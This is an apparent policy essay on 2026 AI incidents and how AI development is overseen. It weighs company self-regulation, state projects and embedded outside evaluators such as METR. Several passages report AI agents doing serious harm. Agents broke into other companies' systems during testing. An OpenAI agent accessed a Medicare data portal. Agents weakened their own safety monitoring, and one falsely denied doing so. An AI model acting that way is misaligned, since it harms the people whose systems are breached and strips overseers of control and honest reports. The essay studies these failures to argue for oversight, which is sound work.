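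CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* report that Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their own models. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Calculating an accident rate would also require the number of tasks the agents attempted.

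OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia reflects worse on the company than the breach itself. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government only learned of it in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Either OpenAI knew in June and kept a victim uninformed for months, or it found out much later because its monitoring was weak.

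Some agents also interfered with the monitoring. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety checks, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The companies sometimes stopped work. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported in August that OpenAI would pause some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a wider halt from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains those models without live internet access and has a system that can cut off a model's output within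 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition prevents companies from stopping. But they were short, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume. By contrast, when the CDC suspended work at the Army's Fort Detrick institute in 2019, some of the work resumed only after four months, and the Army could not overrule the CDC.

Both companies have also brought in outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The company compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently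 within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the AI assessors' authority, because a bank can't lawfully send its examiners away, while the assessors are there by agreement. Neither company has given them the power to stop a training run. Still, METR can work inside Anthropic and publish what it finds, which GAO can seldom do at the NSA.

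### State control, company control or outside checks

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence against letting AI companies regulate themselves, but only weak evidence that a state project would be safer. A classified project would probably have kept its models on isolated networks, which would have prevented the break-ins during tests. But restricting network access doesn't require government ownership, and OpenAI has since cut off internet access during frontier training. Agencies have also made simple errors with dangerous equipment, such as the miswired alarm at Volk Field, and some have waited far longer than three months to tell the people affected.

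The choice between a company and a state project depends largely on what would happen to outside inspection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company catches 90% of its dangerous faults and independent assessors catch half of the rest, so that 5% get through. A more careful state project might catch 93% by itself, but if secrecy kept assessors out, 7% would get through, compared with the company's 5%. To do as well as the company, the state project would need outsiders to catch at least 29% of the faults it missed.

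This favours independent checks on both companies and agencies over moving AI development from companies to the government. The assessors now inside the companies would need a legal right to stay, protection from dismissal, and either the power to halt dangerous work or quick access to a regulator that can halt it. They should also be able to warn victims promptly. A government project would need cleared assessors with the same rights, because its managers would also have deadlines and the public would see less of their work.

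Inspectors may not be enough if foreign governments can steal model weights from any private company, even one that has the state's help. A heavily guarded government site might then be less risky. But if a company merely expelled its assessors after a critical report, Congress could mandate their access without taking over the company.
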